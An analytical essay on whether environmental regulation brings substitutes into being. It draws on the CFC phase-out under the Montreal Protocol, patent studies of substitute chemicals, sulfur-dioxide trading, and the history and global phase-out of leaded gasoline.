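After DuPont committed to giving up CFCs, its timetable for a substitute shortened quickly. In 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993. That September DuPont announced it would start in 1990 at Corpus Christi, Texas, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*. In 1989 it was still promising production by the end of 1990, several months ahead of its British rival ICI. Its first refrigerants of this type reached the market in 1991. Announcements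 made while competing for customers are poor evidence of what a company can do, but in this case sales followed only slightly late.

The companies saved time partly by overlapping the readiness stages. By January 1988 more than a dozen producers had agreed to share the cost of toxicity tests on HFC-134a and another candidate, which they expected to take five to seven years. DuPont was thus planning to start commercial production three to five years before the last results were due. Andersen and colleagues recall that carmakers also jointly promised to adopt HFC-134a as soon as it was available, before regulators had approved it. The promise gave producers the confidence to invest sooner than the Protocol required.

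### What Parson and his critics disagree about

Parson's case against the substitute-first account is based on chronology. Parson dates the breakthroughs to early 1988 and the years after, and says there were many, each for a particular chemical in a particular use. The documents from 1987 and 1988 support this chronology well.

In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Roger Pielke Jr. puts more weight on the work of the 1970s. He cites DuPont's 1980 patent and more than 20 patent applications for alternatives that the company filed around the time of the treaty. In 1988 the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market". Pielke concludes that DuPont supported regulation because it saw a commercial opportunity.

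This evidence is weaker than it looks. After the 1980 patent, HFC-134a was still at the first stage of readiness. The remark about the market came after the treaty, when regulation had already created the opportunity. Patents filed just before the signing may show only that DuPont expected regulation.

Pielke has also moved closer to Parson's view. In the Dialogue Earth essay, an earlier version of the same argument, he wrote that DuPont's opportunity existed "solely because of technological substitutes". In the revised essay, he wrote that it existed solely because of the *need* for them. That need came from the prospect of regulation. He also added "and vice versa" to a heading that had credited technology with enabling political action.

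A stronger version of the substitute-first story holds that DuPont had a secret breakthrough and that American negotiators pushed the treaty through to help it beat its European rivals. Parson traces this claim to a 1993 article in *International Environmental Affairs*, written after interviews with ICI executives. Parson does not name the article, but the description fits one that Maxwell published there that year with Sanford Weiner. Maxwell and Briscoe's later account doesn't depend on a breakthrough. They mention one only as a suspicion among European producers, and they describe DuPont's progress as limited.

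With the secret breakthrough set aside, Parson and his critics disagree less about the facts than about how much weight to give the prospect of a substitute. Everyone agrees that the basic chemistry was known by 1980 and that nobody could buy HFC-134a in 1987. The expectation of a substitute probably made the 50% cut somewhat easier to accept, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that governments acted because replacements were ready. Business students may still get that idea from INSEAD's teaching case *DuPont's Choice* (2026), whose summary first describes innovation creating the alternative and then mentions the Montreal Protocol as the solution.

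### How companies affected the phase-outs of 1990 and 1992

But once the treaty existed, Falkner argues, companies largely determined how fast governments could tighten it, because governments never seriously considered running their own research programs and depended on industry to tell them what was feasible.

DuPont's March 1988 announcement split the industry and made a complete phase-out a respectable goal. In December Hoechst, the largest German producer, also endorsed a phase-out, and in April 1989 it set itself a 1995 deadline. Germany pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster. The Community agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and a day later President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would do the same, "provided that safe substitutes are available".

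Falkner's dates do not always support the view that companies caused the change in policy. The European Community had decided by March 1989, before Hoechst announced its deadline. Hoechst's first endorsement was a response to a German parliamentary commission's call for a 95% cut. Hoechst also earned only about 0.5% of its revenue from CFCs and was moving out of cheap bulk chemicals anyway.

The argument is more persuasive for the London negotiations of June 1990. The European Community wanted to end CFC production in 1997, a date Hoechst had said it could meet. The United States and Japan preferred 2000, and DuPont doubted that 1997 was possible. The governments settled on 2000.

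By then they also had expert advice on each use. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had set up technical panels on solvents, sprays, fire extinguishers and other uses, and it summarized their findings for the governments reviewing the treaty (UNEP 1989). The panels judged that countries could cut the five controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. This advice may have been biased toward optimism, since UNEP favored experts from organizations that had already promised to give up the chemicals. But progress soon justified it. In 1991 UNEP's experts predicted that virtually all CFC use could end between 1995 and 1997, and in November 1992 governments meeting in Copenhagen moved the deadline to 1996 with little argument.

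The 50% cut of 1987 therefore fits the ban-first account, but by 1992 governments were mostly responding to substitutes that firms had developed after that cut. The stepwise account fits the decisions as a whole better than either of the others.

### Solvents, refrigerators and the limits of DuPont's influence

Progress also depended on the companies that used CFCs. Chemical companies had warned that CFC-113, a solvent, would be the hardest of the major CFCs to replace. Electronics firms called it essential in 1987, and the American military required its suppliers to use CFC solvents. Yet world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, as electronics firms found other ways to clean circuit boards or stopped needing to clean them. Falkner explains that the solvent was a small part of these firms' costs, they had no close ties to the chemical industry, and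 they were used to changing their methods.

Refrigeration companies moved much more slowly. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. They worked closely with the chemical producers and waited for them to supply a new fluid. Engineers had already developed refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons, but manufacturers had rejected them.

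In 1992 the environmental group Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company, DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten of these refrigerators. By 1996 the technology had 90% of the German household market. It made no headway in the United States, where safety rules effectively kept it out and manufacturers had already invested in HFC-134a. The claim that no substitute was ready sometimes meant only that the usual suppliers were not selling one.

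Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the applications that once used ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to DuPont's type of solution, HFCs, which also warm the climate. In the other 85%, users had adopted different technologies, contained the chemicals better or done without the product.

The phase-out eventually went too fast for some users. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, ahead of the legal deadline. American carmakers were only about to start installing air conditioners that used HFC-134a, and they protested that 140 million cars on the road would need CFCs for servicing. The US government, which had been encouraging an early exit, had to ask DuPont to continue production for another year.

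Companies that had helped to speed up the end of CFCs later worked to delay the end of HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less. Producers had invested heavily in HCFCs as temporary replacements for CFCs and wanted to protect that investment. In Copenhagen, governments agreed to end most HCFC use by 2020, but American negotiators won permission to use HCFCs until 2030 in air conditioners for large buildings.

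### Asthma inhalers and illegal CFC-11

A few uses of CFCs still had no substitute ready when the deadline arrived. Many people with asthma relied on inhalers that used CFCs to push a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. The 1996 phase-out in rich countries allowed exemptions for "essential" uses. To qualify, a use had to be either necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and it had to have no technically and economically feasible alternative. Governments had to apply periodically and justify the quantities they asked for.

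Replacing CFCs was harder in inhalers than in hairspray. Manufacturers had to redesign valves and reformulate drugs, then show regulators that patients received a safe and effective dose. American regulators approved the first albuterol inhaler without CFCs, which used HFC-134a as the propellant, in 1996. They allowed CFC versions of the drug until the end of 2008, and a few other CFC inhalers until the end of 2013. One approved product was not enough for regulators to end sales of the CFC versions. They also wanted to be sure that manufacturers could supply everyone and that patients could use and afford the new inhalers, which were patented and cost more than the generic ones they replaced. Exempting inhalers let governments ban CFCs in almost all other uses without waiting for inhaler manufacturers to switch.

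CFC-11 was once a common gas for making insulating foam. Replacements were in wide use by 2010, when the Montreal Protocol ended production in developing countries, but some foam makers still found CFC-11 cheaper. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual worldwide emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%, after 2012. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

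The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 and said it saved them money and made better foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to attribute 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China's government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The substitute was good enough that governments banned CFC-11 and most manufacturers gave it up, but as long as CFC-11 was cheaper, enforcing the ban still took inspectors and a monitoring network.

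## Do bans bring substitutes into being? Evidence from patents

DuPont's spending on CFC substitutes rose and fell with the threat of regulation, but DuPont was only one company, and it had reasons to slant its account. Patents offer a broader record, with dated applications from hundreds of firms.

### What a patent can date

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how it works. Researchers usually date an invention by its patent application, because approval is slow. Approval took more than four years, on average, for the European chemical patents that Roger (2022) studied in *Essays on the Economics of Competition and Innovation under Environmental Regulation*.

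Chemicals suit this method well. Rivals can often work out what a product contains by analyzing it, so secrecy does little to protect a new chemical and firms tend to patent it instead. Researchers can also search patents by computer for a molecule's name, although HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names.

Patents can still mislead. A firm may keep a manufacturing process secret or delay its application. Research also takes time to produce anything worth patenting. The economist David Popp found an average lag of 3.7 years between a change in energy prices and the patents that followed. Patents also vary greatly in value, and most are worth little. Nor does a patent show that a product is ready or ever will be. DuPont's 1980 patent on a way of making HFC-134a came 11 years before the company sold its first refrigerants of that type.

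### Fourteen molecules before and after 1987

Dugoua used patents to test whether the Montreal Protocol led to research on substitutes. She searched American patents and scientific articles for 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from the December 1988 report on how such chemicals would behave in the atmosphere, and the other two, both for foams, came from histories of the Protocol. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the 14.

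Few of these documents date from before 1987. The yearly numbers were nearly flat until then and climbed steeply afterwards. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year to about 30.

The American ban on CFC sprays in 1978 had produced no such rise in patents, which makes sense because spray makers could already buy pumps and hydrocarbon propellants. But patent counts can also miss a lot of research. DuPont's large program of the late 1970s barely affected them.

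Chemical research might have grown after 1987 even without the treaty. To allow for this, Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, substances such as benzene and formaldehyde that American law listed in 1990 as harmful to health or the environment. Many of these have similar industrial uses to the CFC substitutes, but the Protocol did not affect them.

Her first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. In an invented example, patents on a typical substitute rise from 5 to 30 a year, while patents on a typical pollutant rise from 5 to 9. Assuming the substitutes would also have gained 4 without the treaty, the treaty accounts for the other 21. That assumption is reasonable only if the two groups had similar trends before the treaty, so Dugoua chose the 28 pollutants whose earlier trends were closest to those of the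 substitutes.

The second method, synthetic control, treats all 14 substitutes as a single group and compares it with a weighted mix of pollutants. The weights are chosen so that the mix matches the group's record up to 1985, and the gap that opens after that is the estimated effect. Dugoua then repeated the analysis for each pollutant, as if the treaty had applied to it, and found that most of the resulting estimates were smaller than the one for the substitutes.

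| Method | Increase in patents | Increase in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after 1987, with no comparison group | 551% | 594% |
| Difference-in-differences | Almost 400% | More than 500% |
| Synthetic control | About 135% | About 180% |

The lower figures are safer to quote because the first two methods count a patent once for each substitute it mentions, and more than a third of the patents mention several. Synthetic control counts each of those patents only once.

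Even the lower figures may be somewhat high, because Dugoua took most of the molecules from a list drawn up after the treaty. By then the industry had decided which candidates deserved attention, so research on those molecules had probably grown more than research on all the candidates known in 1986. But this selection can't easily explain why the rise began when it did.

The estimates run to 1992 for patents and 1995 for articles, so they also include the effects of the stricter deadlines agreed in 1990 and 1992 and of the national laws that implemented them. This makes them better evidence about ozone regulation as a whole than about the original 50% cut agreed in 1987. They have held up well so far. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the article in June 2023, days after Dugoua completed the version with these figures, and published it in 2025.

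### Did firms have a hidden breakthrough?

Dugoua argues that if firms had already done the research and were waiting to patent it, there should have been a burst of applications within a few months of governments signing the treaty in September 1987. These firms would have hurried to apply because their inventions had suddenly become more valuable and several competitors were working on the same molecules.

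The monthly counts rise gradually over the next two years rather than in a burst, and most of the patents that DuPont and its American rival Allied obtained date from after 1989. The rise also did not depend on firms with earlier work to reveal. 87% of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before. These newcomers filed 43% of the patents, and at first their applications grew about as fast as those of the experienced firms.

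Secrecy would also have been difficult because producers had to show that each chemical worked in a particular use, which they could hardly do without involving customers such as electronics manufacturers.

These tests are good evidence that companies had no stockpile of finished inventions, but do not rule out that some had a head start. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied both applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, so the two companies must have done at least some of that work before the treaty existed.

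Dugoua also considered whether worried consumers, rather than the treaty, had pushed firms into research. Six of the molecules had only industrial uses that consumers never see, such as cooling large buildings or cleaning precision parts. Patents on almost all of these rose sharply too, so consumer pressure is unlikely to have been the main cause. The alarming scientific findings of March 1988 remain a possible cause, because they could have convinced industrial firms that stricter rules were coming.

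The best evidence that firms acted early comes from Roger, who looked at which patents their owners chose to keep. Owners must pay regular fees to keep a patent in force, so they tend to drop those they consider worthless. Roger tracked the renewal in Germany of European patents filed between 1979 and 1983, before negotiations began. Patents on substitutes seemed to gain value around 1985, when governments signed a preliminary ozone treaty in Vienna, and again when the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989. Among patents filed during the negotiations, in 1984–87, 53 mentioned only substitutes and 34 mentioned only CFCs, whereas the two groups had been about equal before. Roger concludes that firms partly anticipated the Protocol, and that Sunstein was right to say industry had already begun to develop substitutes.

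The samples are very small, as Roger acknowledges, and the method could not produce estimates for some of the years around the signing. The estimates also suggest that patents on CFCs gained value in 1989 and 1990, which is odd if the treaty was making CFCs obsolete. An old patent that becomes valuable after a treaty shows that someone had a useful idea earlier, but not that anyone had a product ready to sell.

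Still, firms may have anticipated the treaty to some extent. Dugoua's rise in patents becomes statistically clear in 1989, only two years after the signing, faster than Popp's average lag of 3.7 years. That timing fits the company records, which show that DuPont resumed its research in 1986 when the threat of regulation returned.

### Did the first cuts make later ones cheaper?

Dugoua describes the 1987 agreement as a modest but binding first step. The first cuts in CFC use were cheap, because users could recycle the chemicals, waste less of them or, in products such as fast-food packaging, switch to HCFC-22. Further cuts would be expensive, though it was uncertain how expensive. Governments therefore agreed to roughly the cuts that industry thought it could manage with enough research. In her view, that research made the stricter decisions of 1990 and 1992 easier to accept.

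The dates support the second half of this account better than the first. By November 1992, firms had been patenting substitutes at a much higher rate for several years. But DuPont promised to give up CFCs in March 1988, and the European Community had decided on a phase-out by March 1989, when the rise in patents had barely begun. Those early commitments must have depended mostly on new science and on hopes for future research. It is reasonable to infer that research made the later deadlines cheaper to meet, and the progress that UNEP's experts reported supports this. But patent counts do not measure cost, and Dugoua did not measure the saving directly.

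### Were the replacements safer?

More research helps only if it leads to safer products. All 14 of the molecules Dugoua studied are either HCFCs, which still damage the ozone layer, or HFCs, which warm the climate. Using the number of patents on them to measure success ignores these harms.

*Rethinking Directed Technical Change* (Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure safety as well. It studies the Stockholm Convention, a treaty that took effect in 2004 and banned or restricted 12 persistent organic pollutants. These are highly toxic chemicals that break down very slowly and build up in living things. They include the insecticides DDT and dieldrin, and PCBs, which manufacturers used in electrical equipment.

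Biggi and colleagues used a database that classifies chemicals by structure and function to list 283 possible substitutes. They found 21,305 inventions containing at least one of these, filed around the world between 1965 and 2014. They then used software to predict each compound's toxicity from its structure. They called an invention "regrettable" if it contained a compound that was both persistent and highly toxic, either to people or to aquatic life. By this test, 3,943 inventions were regrettable, 11,624 were safer, and the rest fell in between.

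They then compared the regrettable inventions with safer ones from unrelated technical fields. After 2004, regrettable inventions increased by 150% worldwide relative to the comparison group, and by 135% in the United States. The increase was 401% for substitutes for dieldrin, 54% for substitutes for DDT, and 12% for substitutes for dioxins and furans. The small increase for dioxins and furans is reassuring about the method, because they are unwanted by-products that nobody needs to replace.

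Biggi and colleagues offer two explanations. Chemists and manufacturers may find it easier to vary a familiar molecule than to start again, and companies may obey the wording of a ban while ignoring its purpose. Both fit earlier cases of regrettable substitution, such as the replacement of bisphenol A with chemically similar compounds.

However, the study doesn't show that the treaty encouraged harmful substitutes instead of safer ones. The comparison group comes from unrelated fields, so we can't tell from the 150% figure whether safer substitutes for the banned chemicals grew less, as much or more. Over the whole period, safer inventions outnumbered harmful ones by almost three to one.

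It is also doubtful that most of these inventions were substitutes. The tire maker Goodyear is among the six largest owners of the patents, although most of the banned chemicals were pesticides. The database probably includes many compounds that resemble a banned chemical but weren't developed to replace one. Candidates chosen partly for their resemblance to toxic chemicals are also more likely to be toxic.

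The DDT record also fits poorly with the idea that bans generally push firms toward close chemical relatives of the banned substance. If they did, regrettable American inventions related to DDT should have increased after the United States banned it in 1972, but they declined. The study is a good reason to distrust patent counts that ignore safety, but it is weaker evidence that the Stockholm Convention made chemical innovation more dangerous.

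### Rules that led to little research

Other environmental rules have had mixed results. One of the successes in Hart's review is the scrubber, a device that removes sulfur dioxide from power-plant smoke. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) traces how government action shaped its development. Utilities had predicted that installing scrubbers under the Clean Air Act of 1970 would bankrupt them, but the devices proved inexpensive. Regulation was one reason, and another was that EPA helped pay for three pilot plants that tested competing designs.

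The rules affected the kind of research as well as the amount. Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* finds that requiring new plants to install scrubbers led to patents that made scrubbers cheaper to run, but finds little sign that these patents helped scrubbers remove more pollution. Once a plant had installed the required device, it gained little from cleaning its smoke further.

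In 1990 Congress replaced this approach with tradable permits. The government capped total emissions, and plants that cut more than they had to could sell their spare permits. Many economists expected this to encourage innovation, since a plant could profit from every extra cut. Yet Legal Planet's *Pollution markets haven't stimulated innovation* (2012) quotes Margaret Taylor's finding that patenting peaked before trading began and reached its low point a few years into trading. According to R&D World, patenting fell to levels not seen since 1970.

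Many power companies found it easier to comply by switching from high-sulfur coal mined in the eastern United States to low-sulfur coal from the West, which required no new technology. Permits became cheap, and inventors could expect to earn less from better equipment. Emissions fell mostly because firms adopted what they could already buy. Calel's *Adopt or Innovate* describes the same pattern in earlier trading programs for nitrogen oxides, lead and ozone-depleting chemicals.

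The last of these and Dugoua's results can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Much of the early reduction in CFCs came from recycling and other existing methods, while firms were researching new chemicals for the remaining uses.

Hart gives further examples of rules that prompted little innovation. When American regulators limited water pollution from chlorine bleaching in the 1990s, paper mills mostly adopted the best equipment already available, because the rules required nothing better. Fuel-economy standards in the 1990s and 2000s were so loose that carmakers used more efficient engines to sell heavier and more powerful cars.

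A rule may also stimulate research outside the firms it regulates. China introduced strict vehicle-emission standards in 2016 and monitored 117 heavily polluted cities especially closely. UCLA Anderson Review's *Strict Emissions Rules in China Spur Automotive Innovations* describes a study by Yiting Deng and colleagues that compared patents from these cities with those from the rest of the country between 2014 and 2018. The two groups had similar numbers of patents beforehand, but the closely monitored cities had more after 2017. Universities accounted for the largest increase, and domestic car brands had no significant increase. China was also promoting electric vehicles heavily at the time, so some of the increase may be due to that policy rather than the standards.

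Firms do little new research in response to a rule when they can comply with something they can already buy, as spray makers did in 1978 and power companies did in the 1990s. The large increase in patents after 1987 is therefore further evidence that substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration were not ready when governments signed the Protocol.

### Rules that never passed

Each of these studies starts with a rule that a government adopted and then looks for research related to it. None includes rules that governments rejected or never proposed, so none can show how much the prospect of a substitute helped a rule pass.

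That prospect may have mattered a great deal. Taylor told Berkeley Lab that "policymakers also seldom set targets they don't have evidence that industry can meet." If she is right, the rules economists can study are mostly ones that someone could already see how to meet. Hart lists a promising technical path among the conditions that make firms respond to regulation with research. Hart's example is CFCs, whose producers believed they could develop new compounds for existing air conditioners.

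The 1987 negotiators knew of these candidates too. The patent record is strong evidence that regulation sped up the development of those molecules into products, but it cannot show whether governments would have agreed to halve CFC use if chemists had had no candidates.

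## Lead in motor fuel

American oil companies were selling alternatives to leaded gasoline in the 1920s, but the federal government did not begin to restrict leaded gasoline until the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. CFCs had nearly the opposite history. In 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use when they had promising candidates but no finished replacement for the main refrigerant.

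### What lead does in an engine

In a gasoline engine, a spark lights the fuel and the flame should spread smoothly across the cylinder. Knock occurs when some of the fuel explodes by itself before the flame reaches it. Vaclav Smil (2023) explains in *Hitting the Books* that severe knock can break piston rings and melt pistons. A fuel's octane rating measures its resistance to knock. Engines designed for higher-octane fuel can compress it more before lighting it, which gives more power and better mileage.

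Tetraethyl lead is a cheap way to raise octane. Thomas Midgley, who later helped develop CFCs, discovered this in December 1921 while working for Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors (GM). About three grams, costing roughly a penny, treated a gallon of fuel. GM's early contracts with oil companies equated that dose with adding 40% benzene.

| Other ways to raise octane | How they work | Main drawback |
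|---|---|---|
| More refining | Refiners break up or rearrange the molecules in gasoline | Requires new equipment |
| Ethanol | Refiners blend in alcohol, usually made from crops | Long cost more than leaded gasoline |
| Aromatics, such as benzene and toluene | Refiners blend in knock-resistant compounds from oil or coal | Benzene causes cancer |
| MTBE | Refiners blend in an additive made from methanol | Can pollute groundwater |

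### Why ethanol lost in the 1920s

Engineers knew that ethanol prevented knock before they knew that lead did. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (William Kovarik, 1994) draws on GM files that became public only in 1991. The files show that two months before the discovery, Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on a 30% alcohol blend. In 1922 he still called alcohol "the fuel of the future". GM originally saw lead partly as a step toward alcohol, since engines built for high compression could switch to alcohol more easily when oil ran out.

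Ethanol was already in use as a motor fuel abroad. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, cites a 1925 US Commerce Department report that described routine use of alcohol blends in about two dozen other countries. But the United States made far too little alcohol. Kettering said around 1921 that the country's entire industrial output equaled less than 4% of its fuel demand, so even a 20% blend would have needed more than five times as much. Prohibition, which outlawed alcoholic drinks from 1920, made it hard to obtain alcohol even for experiments.

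Estimates of the farmland required differ greatly because they assume different amounts of ethanol. A 1919 DuPont study found that replacing all gasoline with ethanol would take 50 to 60% of the country's grain and sugar crops. Smil reports that a 20% blend would have taken about 9%. Price was a more lasting obstacle. Kovarik, who thinks the companies should have chosen ethanol, concedes in *Special motives* that it cost more than leaded gasoline from the 1920s through the 1980s.

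Other substitutes were closer to ready. In 1925 Frank Howard of Standard Oil of New Jersey, GM's partner in selling lead, wrote to Kettering that benzene blends were at least as good as leaded gasoline. Standard's benzene blend was so popular around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it with the leaded product. Refiners were also learning to make better gasoline without additives. Their improvements raised octane by 20 to 30 points, compared with about 9 for the usual dose of lead.

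In public the companies denied that any of this was possible. Five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey had died of lead poisoning in October 1924, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey had banned sales of leaded gasoline. Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that lead was "the only material available". In May the US Public Health Service held a conference on the dangers of leaded gasoline. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, urged the chemists there to find something else. According to the New York World, the organizers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have safer additives, but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's scope.

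Kovarik attributes the choice of lead to profit. In 1923 Midgley expected to capture at least 20% of the gasoline market and collect three cents per treated gallon, which would have brought in tens of millions of dollars a year. Smil adds that ethanol would have required a large new industry that GM could not control. Kovarik is a severe critic of the companies, but his evidence that they knew of alternatives is strong because it comes from their own correspondence.

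It is less certain that the denial prevented a federal ban. The Public Health Service had no legal power to impose one. Its expert committee studied garage workers and drivers for a few months, found some damage to blood cells but no outright poisoning, and concluded in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. The committee warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and asked for further research. The government would probably have reached the same decision if Midgley had told the truth. The denial may have mattered more to the states and cities, which could ban leaded gasoline and had briefly done so.

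The Public Health Service did not carry out the further research. For the next four decades, most research on lead's effects came from Robert Kehoe, who was both a professor in Cincinnati and the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard had created to sell lead. Kehoe taught that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this view, reporting that the air of the Northern Hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead.

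Ethanol and benzene worked as substitutes for lead throughout this period, but that did not give anyone with the power to ban lead enough reason to do so.

### How the catalytic converter removed lead

The first effective restriction came from a law about other pollutants, the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel by 90%. A technology-forcing rule like this works only if firms believe the government will enforce it. GM chose the catalytic converter as the best way to comply. This device sits in the exhaust system, and its platinum surfaces turn these gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins those surfaces. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer stood to lose money if drivers gave up leaded fuel.

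From July 1974, EPA required most gas stations to offer unleaded gasoline. Carmakers had to give cars with catalytic converters a filler inlet too narrow for a leaded pump's nozzle, and converters became mandatory in the 1975 models. As new cars replaced old ones, demand therefore shifted from leaded to unleaded gasoline.

Limits meant to protect health took much longer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued EPA in 1972 to make it remove lead from gasoline, according to NRDC's *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe*. EPA announced limits in 1973, but Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges struck them down in late 1974. The full court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that EPA could act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm. After further delays, the limits took effect in October 1979, five years after unleaded gasoline became widely available.

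Limits on refiners and the replacement of old cars reduced lead use at the same time. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) cites an EPA analysis that attributes about 36% of the fall in lead use between 1979 and 1988 to the limits. The replacement of old cars accounts for the rest. Without the limits, lead use would not have fallen to its 1981 level until around 1987. The replacement of old cars would eventually have eliminated lead from American cars even if no official had ever accepted that it harmed children.

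### The American phase-down of the 1980s

EPA set its limits in grams of lead per gallon, averaged over three months.

| From | Limit for most refineries | Gasoline included in the average |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5, or 0.8 in the first year for those making more unleaded | Leaded and unleaded |
| November 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded only |
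| January 1996 | Ban in road vehicles | All |

The 1982 change from 0.5 to 1.1 tightened the regulation, although the limit rose. Under the earlier rule, a refinery could keep plenty of lead in its leaded gasoline, or even add more, if it also made enough unleaded to bring down the average. The 1982 rule removed that option.

The tightening surprised people because the Reagan administration had announced in 1981 that it would review the limits, and everyone expected it to weaken them. In *Leading the Charge*, Alan Loeb describes how many refiners, after opposing lead regulation since the 1920s, turned against the administration's plan. They had already paid for equipment to make high-octane gasoline without lead and did not want competitors to avoid the same expense. Puller's model predicts this kind of behavior from firms that are ahead of their competitors in substitutes. Public opinion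 and new evidence from the Centers for Disease Control about lead's health effects also helped defeat the plan.

Small refineries, which faced higher costs, won the right to buy lead credits from other refineries. In a hypothetical example, a large refinery that made 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline with 0.8 grams of lead per gallon, under the limit of 1.1 grams, could sell the unused 30 million grams to a refinery that exceeded the limit. In 1985 EPA also let refineries save credits for later use, and they saved 10.6 billion grams. Newell and Rogers report estimates that trading and saving credits cut the industry's costs by hundreds of millions of dollars.

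The system also attracted about 600 fuel blenders that EPA had not expected, mostly large service stations. They added alcohol to leaded gasoline, which lowered the amount of lead per gallon and earned them credits to sell. Their reports were full of errors, and some participants claimed credits for gasoline that nobody had made. False credits were hard to trace because they could be traded several times before EPA noticed them.

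### What made refineries install new equipment

In *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (2001), Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell studied how 378 refineries, nearly every one in the country, responded between 1971 and 1995. They looked at isomerization, a process that raises gasoline's octane by rearranging some of its molecules. It was new in the early 1970s, and refiners installed it almost entirely to replace lead. Kerr and Newell estimated how the likelihood that a refinery without the equipment would install it in a given year depended on the refinery's size and sophistication, the cost of the equipment and the strictness of the rules.

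Kerr and Newell measured the strictness of regulation on a scale from no regulation to almost no lead. Each increase of a tenth of the scale made a refinery about 40% more likely to install the equipment, which was enough to explain virtually all the installations in the period. The price of the equipment fell by about 30% over the same years. The estimated effect of this fall was in the expected direction but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

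These findings support the ban-first account of how a substitute spreads, with two qualifications. The process already existed, so the rules led refiners to buy a technology rather than invent one. The scale also rises as new cars replace old ones, so it reflects both the health limits and the effect of catalytic converters.

Trading changed which refineries invested. Small and simple refineries were much less likely to install isomerization when they could buy credits instead, and the gap in adoption between them and large, sophisticated refineries widened. This saved money, because the refineries that could replace lead most cheaply replaced more of it. Newell and Rogers caution that this pattern doesn't show whether trading increased the total amount of new equipment. A rigid limit might have led to more, since every refinery would have had to comply on its own.

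EPA had expected the 0.1-gram limit to cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and to bring benefits of $7.8 billion, or about $1.9 billion without the estimated effects on blood pressure. It calculated that a complete ban in 1988 would also be worthwhile, but waited because it believed some older engines needed a little lead to protect their valves. By 1995 leaded gasoline made up only 0.6% of sales, so the 1996 ban, which did not cover aircraft, changed little.

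### Harms of the replacements

Isomerization replaced about 40% of the octane refiners lost in the last stage of the phase-down. Additives, including MTBE, replaced about a third, and other refining processes replaced most of the rest.

MTBE turned out to be a regrettable substitution. It dissolves easily in water, so when gasoline leaks from a storage tank, it can spread into wells. Kovarik, in *ETHYL*, notes that Californians blamed it for contaminating water supplies and that ethanol has since replaced it, especially there. Ethanol has a drawback too. Smil calculates that making it took almost exactly a third of the American corn harvest in 2020.

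Replacing lead was still worthwhile. The average blood lead level of young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Waiting for a replacement with no drawbacks would have left children exposed to a much greater harm than MTBE caused.

### Why some countries took decades longer

Japan banned leaded gasoline in the 1980s, and Algeria sold it until 2021. Both could have used the same substitutes, so the existence of those substitutes cannot explain why Japan acted decades earlier.

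The political scientist Jale Tosun found that countries phased out lead sooner if they had higher incomes and more environmental groups, while international ties had no reliable effect. This summary comes from LEAD Action News' *We Are Making A Difference* (2008), the newsletter of one such group, which had an interest in the result. Countries with more environmental groups may also have other things that help, such as a free press. But some poorer countries moved quickly. Magda Lovei (1997), in *Phasing Out Lead From Gasoline in Central and Eastern Europe*, lists El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua and Thailand among those that had eliminated lead by the end of 1996. The European Union did not ban most leaded gasoline until 2000.

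A country that imported all its gasoline could switch by ordering unleaded, while a country with an old refinery had to pay to modernize it. In 2002, when 117 countries still used leaded gasoline, UNEP began a campaign to end it. Rob de Jong, who led UNEP's work on transport, told the journalist Ingrid Lobet (2021), in *Finally, the end of leaded gas*, that his team used this difference in East Africa. They went to Kenya's neighbors, such as Rwanda and Uganda, instead of asking Kenya to invest in its refinery. The neighbors then told Kenya they would buy elsewhere unless it supplied unleaded fuel. Most of Africa had stopped using leaded gasoline by 2006.

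Politics affected whether governments made the investment. Lovei found that Central European countries were removing lead partly because they wanted to join the European Union and had to match its rules. Further east, governments paid little attention to lead, and their refineries had serious economic problems.

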